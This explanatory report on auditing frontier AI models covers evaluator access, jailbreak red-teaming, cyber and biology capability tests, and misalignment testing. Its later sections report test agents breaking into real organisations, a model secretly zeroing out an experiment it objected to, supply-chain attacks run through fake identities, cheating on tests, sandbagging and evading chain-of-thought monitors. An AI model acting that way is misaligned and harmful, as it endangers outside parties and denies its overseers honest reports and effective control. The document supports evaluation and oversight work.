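To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and software, computing hardware, and governance. But broader examinations are harder to do precisely. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who is one of the paper's 48 authors, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results. An auditor may therefore have to report precise findings about individual models alongside a rougher judgement of the company as a whole.

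### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define exactly what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the requirement concrete by sorting the possible kinds of access.

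With *black-box access*, the auditor sends prompts and reads the model's responses. The developer can still provide much more than an ordinary customer gets, including versions saved at different points in training, a version that doesn't refuse requests, a way to turn off the filters, and the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Such access is often enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. It is also unreliable for finding a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger.

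*Grey-box access* lets the auditor see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model begins a forbidden answer with a particular sentence once in a thousand tries. An auditor who could only collect answers would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence at least once. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely the sentence is without waiting for it to appear.

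Grey-box access can also include *fine-tuning*, training the model a little further on the auditor's own data. If a model seems to lack knowledge about pathogens but gives expert answers after a short round of fine-tuning on data that did not contain those answers, the knowledge was probably already in the model. This matters for the biological-weapon claim because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too.

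With *white-box access*, an auditor can read and change a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a prompt. The auditor can also see *gradients*, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Gradients help direct the search for weaknesses, and activations may contain signs that a model is lying. But researchers had shown the value of these methods mainly on models that anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026. AAL-3 requires such access to all of a company's models, so it was far from current practice. Seth and Sankarapu's doubts about studying internal computations also apply, because an auditor with all the weights may still be unable to interpret them.

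Auditors also need information and time. An auditor who had a list of the dual-use biology topics in the training data would know what to ask about, and one who had full reports of the company's own tests could see where the model came close to a threshold. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no information, but METR could not verify it.

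The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. In a week they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access only partly makes up for too little time, because evaluators usually need longer to use it.

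Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which roughly correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access with increasing amounts of information. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers. An AL describes what a developer gives to people testing for dangerous capabilities, whereas the similarly named AAL describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues include *logits*, the raw scores behind the word probabilities, in the black-box access for AAL-1, but Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Because the labels vary between papers, an auditor would do better to list what the developer provided than to rely on them.

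### The argument from evaluation awareness

The AALs mainly concern how far to trust the company. But even an honest company can pass on misleading evidence if its model behaves better when it recognises a test, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, that outside evaluators now need deeper access because of this problem.

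In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Thinking it might be tested evidently made o3 act covertly less often. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment.

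Reading a model's chain of thought reveals that it suspects it is being tested only if it writes the suspicion down. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while methods that examined its activations found signs of the same suspicion in 6.5%. These methods can make mistakes, so 6.5% may not be the true rate, but an outside auditor with access only to the written reasoning might have missed most of the cases.

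Apollo asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress the internal signals linked to being tested, where the developer can do so. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, much of this is black-box or grey-box access, so the proposal is more modest than its title suggests. The clearest white-box request is the ability to suppress internal signals, because this requires changing activations.

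Apollo evaluates models before release, so it would benefit from better access. Its most persuasive proposal is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. If Anthropic's staff had to look inside Mythos Preview to find most of the suspected cases, outsiders who can't do the same have little reason to be as confident.

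### What developers fear from deeper access

Developers have reasonable objections to giving auditors deeper access. Word probabilities may reveal details of a model's design, and activations and gradients could help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even weights. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

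The law can also limit access. Privacy rules protect some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Some members of an international audit team could therefore be barred from seeing evidence they are qualified to examine.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes a cautious view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessments "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and describes developers as choosing their timing and depth. It acknowledges that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle problems, such as coding mistakes or results that change with slight differences in wording. But it warns that exact replication may be infeasible if it would reveal intellectual property or depends on infrastructure the company cannot share securely. This objection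 applies directly to AAL-2, where reproducing some of the company's tests is central.

An auditor working on site can repeat the tests on the developer's own computers, so the weights and software never leave the building. The auditor then has to trust those computers, which is acceptable at AAL-2, where everyone assumes good faith, but not at AAL-4. For remote work, the developer can offer grey-box and some white-box tools through an API without handing over the weights. It can also issue monitored laptops and accounts that expire after an agreed period.

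Giving members of an audit team different levels of access helps protect trade secrets and comply with legal limits. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly let two or three people read the training methods on site and report only their conclusions to colleagues. But then nobody on the team might see enough to notice a problem that spans two sets of documents, which is how abstraction errors arise. A lead auditor with broad access would reduce this risk.

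A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer chip in which a program can process data without exposing it to outsiders. Running an evaluation inside one could hide the auditor's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. The nonprofit OpenMined has tested this with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, using its own PySyft software and Nvidia H100 chips. The tests involved only small systems that were not in commercial use, and the method would have to become much more efficient to work on frontier models.

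Some deeper access has already worked without an enclave. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known vulnerabilities. But a government institute is easier to trust with secrets than a small private evaluator, and filters are less valuable than weights.

Protecting both the developer and the auditor is difficult. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging which files evaluators open and what operations they perform. Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the company cannot observe the tests, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass. A possible compromise is to log file access and the amount of data leaving the system, but not the content of the prompts.

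Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undergo outside assessments that the law does not require. This is weak evidence, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow assessments on their own terms. The merger example is stronger evidence, because it shows firms sharing valuable secrets with outsiders when they have a good enough reason. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good explanation, as financial auditing standards already allow.

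### How quickly findings expire

An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and AAL-1 findings go out of date especially quickly. The model may also change during the audit. An audit lasting twenty business days can be more thorough than one lasting a week, but it also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the final version may differ from the one tested.

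Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the settings and behaviour of the public system, which can change at any time. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change.

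For the biological-weapon claim, the conditions might include the exact biology filter, the tools the model can use, and the list of customers who get a less restricted version. The auditor would also need to watch for changes outside the company, because someone could publish a new jailbreak the day after the audit ends.

There is no consensus on which changes are material. Counting every small adjustment would keep the certificate under review almost all the time, while counting only new models would let a company relax its filters after passing the audit.

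### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They forecast that AAL-2 would be achievable between early and mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect intellectual property. That period has passed, and it is still unclear whether anyone has completed an AAL-2 audit.

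No official body assigns the levels, so an auditor could do enough work for AAL-2 without using the name, and a company could claim AAL-2 for a less thorough audit. METR's work inside Anthropic in late 2026 is an obvious candidate for AAL-2. To qualify, an engagement would have to last months and include grey-box access, unredacted safety cases and interviews across several departments. The auditor would also have to reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that the audited model was the one in use.

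When AVERI launched, Brundage wrote that its pilot projects aimed "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and leading developers have since committed to more outside evaluation. More evaluators could still mean more audits at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. Outsiders often cannot tell how deep an audit went, because contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level and list what the auditor did not examine, including anything the company refused to show.

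## Testing for misuse

Auditors need tests relevant to the claim they are checking, however much access they have. For misuse, a *capability evaluation* measures how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a *safeguard evaluation* measures how hard it is to get that help from the released product.

### From a threat to a result

A capability evaluation starts from a *threat model*, which sets out who might cause harm, how, and what stops them now. For the claim about novices and biological weapons, the person might have an internet connection, some money and no laboratory training. The design of the test depends mostly on what stops this person. Written questions are a reasonable test if novices fail because they cannot find instructions, but if they fail because they lack laboratory skill, a model could answer every question correctly and still be of little use to them.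 In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked researchers for tests built around such bottlenecks.

Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a *proxy task*, a harmless task that requires the same skills. But the proxy may measure something else. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside reviewers check whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Similarly, a model that solves the puzzles in hacking exercises might still be poor at real attacks.

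Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call *elicitation*. They switch off the filters, use a version that doesn't refuse, supply software tools and give the model plenty of time. In one set of hacking tasks, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over the years. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results under this limit understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the tasks no longer measure their ability.

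Evaluators then need to compare the result with what people could do using only books and the internet. The difference the model makes is called *uplift*. A model that writes out a standard laboratory method provides no uplift if a search engine finds the same method in a minute.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the uplift crosses the threshold. The threshold is best set before the results arrive, because a company that wants to release a model will be tempted to call almost any uplift small.

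### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA.

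The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet but no language models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which was the right choice for a test of capability. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

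Whether this supports a developer's claim depends on what "materially help" means. The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chance of success, but it leaves open whether they doubled it. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for a success rate of 18.8% in the internet group. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To raise that chance to 80%, they would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

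Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added the pooled analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered one.

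The proxy could overstate or understate the real risk. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and these steps would make a real attempt harder. But two in five participants with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better than these novices did.

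The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That is a reason for some care, although the funders had no authority over the trial's design and the researchers registered their main measure before it began.

The age of the results is a bigger problem. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which became available two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months after that. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. An auditor could not repeat even the laboratory work for a new model in the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes.

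### An attack on a simulated company network

Evaluators can test for cyberattacks more easily, because the proxy can be a network running real software, which the model can attack many times. AISI built a *cyber range* called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

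According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026 and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such comparisons. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence. It focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment, and no model had completed it until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

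A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower within weeks of the earlier version's failure. AISI had advised against treating that failure as proof that the model could not complete the range. The earlier version had got stuck in a part that involved ordinary IT systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones.

The successes are also limited evidence, because the ranges have no active defenders and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once it had such access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It is now building ranges with active defences, partly because the best models will soon do so well on undefended ranges that the results can't be used to tell them apart.

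### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that completes an attack has shown that it can do so under those conditions, unless it found a leaked answer or the scoring was wrong. A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may have lacked the ability, underperformed on purpose or been unlucky. The evaluators may also have written a poor prompt, supplied a broken tool or allowed too few tokens.

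Evaluators can calculate how often a model might still give a forbidden answer after passing every test. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer, and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual cut-off rules out values of *p* that make this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.03, so 100 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

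If the true rate is 3%, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test does not rule out 3%. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes.

| Attempts by the tester, all failures | Highest success rate still allowed (95% bound) | Chance, at that rate, that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
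|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs to make about 5,840 attempts without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker. A computer can easily make that many attempts on a chatbot, but running that many laboratory trials is impractical.

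The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that attackers will make the same kinds of attempts as the tester. Thousands of attempts provide little evidence if they are all variations on tricks that the developer has already blocked. Real attackers learn from their failures and copy each other's successes, so once someone finds a prompt that works, the next person may succeed on the first try.

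### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard evaluation follows similar steps. Its threat model describes the attacker's skill, time and number of accounts. The testers list requests that the product should refuse and try to get it to answer them. They then judge how harmful the answers could be, since a jailbreak that produces a useless answer does little harm. In July 2026 Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to rate jailbreaks by their impact, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. After the testing, the developer fixes the weaknesses the testers found, and the testers try again.

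OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), for example, describes how AISI began to attack OpenAI's defences against biological misuse in May 2025, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI gave it prototypes of safeguards, a model with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off some defences so that AISI could attack the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers. The two teams met about once a week.

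AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI corrected settings that had let forbidden inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. It also fixed faults in how it enforced its policy, trained some classifiers further, and strengthened its monitoring against the jailbreaks AISI had found.

By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the jailbreak was ready. This is evidence that misuse had become harder, but it also shows that misuse was still possible.

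In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after its release, so this is an example of fast repair rather than successful pre-release testing.

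OpenAI chose which of these examples to publish, so readers cannot tell whether the testers found problems that the company did not address. Less is public about the testing of other developers' models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude at several stages of development. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the announcement later disappeared from its website, according to Fortune (2026).

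### When tests reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for several developers. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

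The same fault affected other developers' tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems.

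Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes how Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test in May and then stopped on its own. Google confirmed the incident only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is too favorable, since Gemini stopped only after it had got into the systems.

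Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had false information about the environment they were running in. This explains much of what happened, but not all of it, since Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped after recognising the same thing, although Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

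AISI also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of 122 runs in late July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI discovered the activity three days after it began and contained it within about an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

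Good elicitation makes such accidents more likely because it involves turning the safeguards off, which leaves only the test environment to protect outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Several developers relied on Irregular, so its error exposed all of them. Irregular has since fixed the known problems and is writing guidance for safer tests.

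Evaluators can also easily miss these events. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, so an auditor reading 100 random transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one. The rate was about one in twelve at AISI, where the internet was open and the task was hard, so a low rate in one environment is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

After these incidents, it would make more sense to hold outside testers to the security standards they expect of developers than to keep tests in-house. Developers could use the incidents to argue for in-house testing, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so in-house tests are not safe by default either. OpenAI is reviewing how its outside testers isolate and monitor models, and when they should stop a test.

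AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic suggests that evaluators tell models plainly which systems are in scope, which takes almost no effort. But if tighter controls make a model fail by stopping it from downloading a tool that a real attacker would have had, the failure is even weaker evidence that the model is safe.

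## Testing for misalignment

Evaluators testing for misuse play the attacker and treat the model as a tool, so they know what they are trying to get out of it. In misalignment testing, they look at what the model does when it has a choice. The model may choose differently if it recognises the test, a problem engineers don't face when they test a bridge's strength.

Evaluators also can't list the harmful acts in advance. A test for help with biological weapons can start from a list of pathogens, but a misaligned model might lie about its work, use a password that nobody gave it, or do something no one has thought of. It might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability in a test. Sandbagging would undermine the misuse tests too, because a model that hid its knowledge of pathogens would look safe to release.

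### Watching what the model does

The most direct method is to put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but has no search tool. An honest model admits that it could not search. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra did.

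OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales software and ambiguous instructions, where every task could be completed safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. The rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra when the models could read the policy on asking for approval, which is included by default for users. An auditor who quotes one of these rates should therefore say whether the policy was in place, especially for Sol.

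In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own misalignment tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). They tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight, among other things. A competitor has more reason than the developer to look hard for faults, but it may hold back because its own models will be tested in return.

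Behavioural tests can catch quite subtle misconduct. Anthropic found transcripts in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI lab and secretly sabotaged it. The model replaced part of the experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. An evaluator who checked only whether the run had finished would have missed it. Several other models also interfered without permission, but they told the user.

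A good result is harder to interpret. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days before its release, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5's reasoning had done so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and there was so little time for testing.

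Apollo declined to give a favourable opinion despite favourable numbers, as a careful auditor should. It had already identified the problem in an earlier study with the MATS research programme, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at recognising tests (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*).

### Automated auditors

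People cannot write and read enough tests to find rare misconduct, so evaluators increasingly use other models to do both. One model might invent a scenario and play the user, the user's colleagues and the software, while another reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious.

OpenAI starts from real work instead of invented scenarios. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed each one up to the final step. Sol and Astra then each produced a new final step, while another model simulated the software they were using. A monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), against 73 for Sol (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra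 extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

The automated method is better than spot checks at finding cases this rare, as long as the replays are realistic and the monitor is reliable.

OpenAI tested how realistic the replays were by asking a model to pick the real transcript from a pair. The model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models that had done the original work. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. This is reassuring about the effect of expressed awareness, but the exclusion could not catch cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

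A bigger worry is that some of the fall in flags may reflect misalignment the monitor missed rather than better behavior by Astra. OpenAI judged misalignment by examining the models' chains of thought, and it also found that Astra's are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

AISI tested Astra and reached a less favourable conclusion than OpenAI did. It had in mind a failure in its own cyber tests, the July incident. Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35, according to AISI's published figures. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

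AISI partly attributes the behaviour to the difficulty of the tasks and to configuration errors that sometimes led agents to conclude, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's view that near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" problem-solving. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use the open internet.

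AISI then built a simulation of these conditions. The model faces a difficult hacking exercise that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and it appears to have accidental internet access. Other language models generate the responses to its actions, so it cannot reach any real system. AISI watched for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

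Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra had not been asked to attack anything outside the exercise, but it created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In early September OpenAI had reported a lower rate from AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 runs. Help Net Security does not explain why the later headline rate is higher. None of these numbers is Astra's "rate of misalignment", because a slightly different test would give a different number.

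Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. In some cases Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

AISI's main doubt about the result is that Astra may have attacked only because it believed that no one could be hurt. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. Evaluation awareness usually weakens the evidence from good behaviour, but here it weakens the evidence from bad behaviour. AISI replies that, in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that makes this mistake could attack a real target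 while believing it is fake.

OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol based on its own tests, but in AISI's test Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because the two organisations put the models in different situations. This is a strong argument for letting outside auditors design their own tests, since AISI would probably have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI if it had only repeated OpenAI's tests. AISI also tested separately for sabotage of AI safety research and found none, so Astra's tendency to attack may be a fairly specific fault.

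Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports milder rule-breaking in every model AISI examined. All of them sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, and Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. This tendency becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts.

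AISI knew which behaviours to look for because earlier models had already shown them. It calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

### Reading the chain of thought

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought partly to distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices. If a model does badly at safety research, its actions may look the same whether it lacks the ability or is holding back. Its written reasoning may show which explanation is right.

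OpenAI measures how well a monitor can detect misbehavior by giving it only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both, and asking what the model did. The score combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything. Monitors that see the reasoning usually do much better than those that see only actions, and longer reasoning generally helps.

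OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, mainly because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In most of the test environments, the gap largely closes when the two models write the same amount, but in a few it remains. For example, researchers gave Astra information that shifted its answers to health questions, and its reasoning gave a seemingly independent justification without mentioning that information.

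Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but a better monitoring score does not always mean a safer model. In one test both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra got the better score because it hid the figures less skilfully.

Astra also has more control over its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their chain of thought, such as writing only in lower-case letters. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this kind of control may also be able to leave an incriminating plan out of its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag without being caught, it could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging.

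OpenAI stresses that it told Astra to evade the monitors, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The results are therefore evidence that Astra can evade the monitors, not that it is inclined to deceive. But auditors use the chain of thought to judge a model's inclinations, and it is weaker evidence once the model can control what it writes there. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

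OpenAI has not established the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra for what its reasoning contained, which is the practice researchers most often warn against. The company promises not to accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. An auditor would need to know the limit to check this promise.

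### Who is asking

A model may also react to the person who is testing it. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) describes experiments in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were well-known people in AI, invented employees of those people's organisations, celebrities and ordinary Americans. Claude saw an email address and a short note about the user, much as it would in normal use of Anthropic's coding tool.

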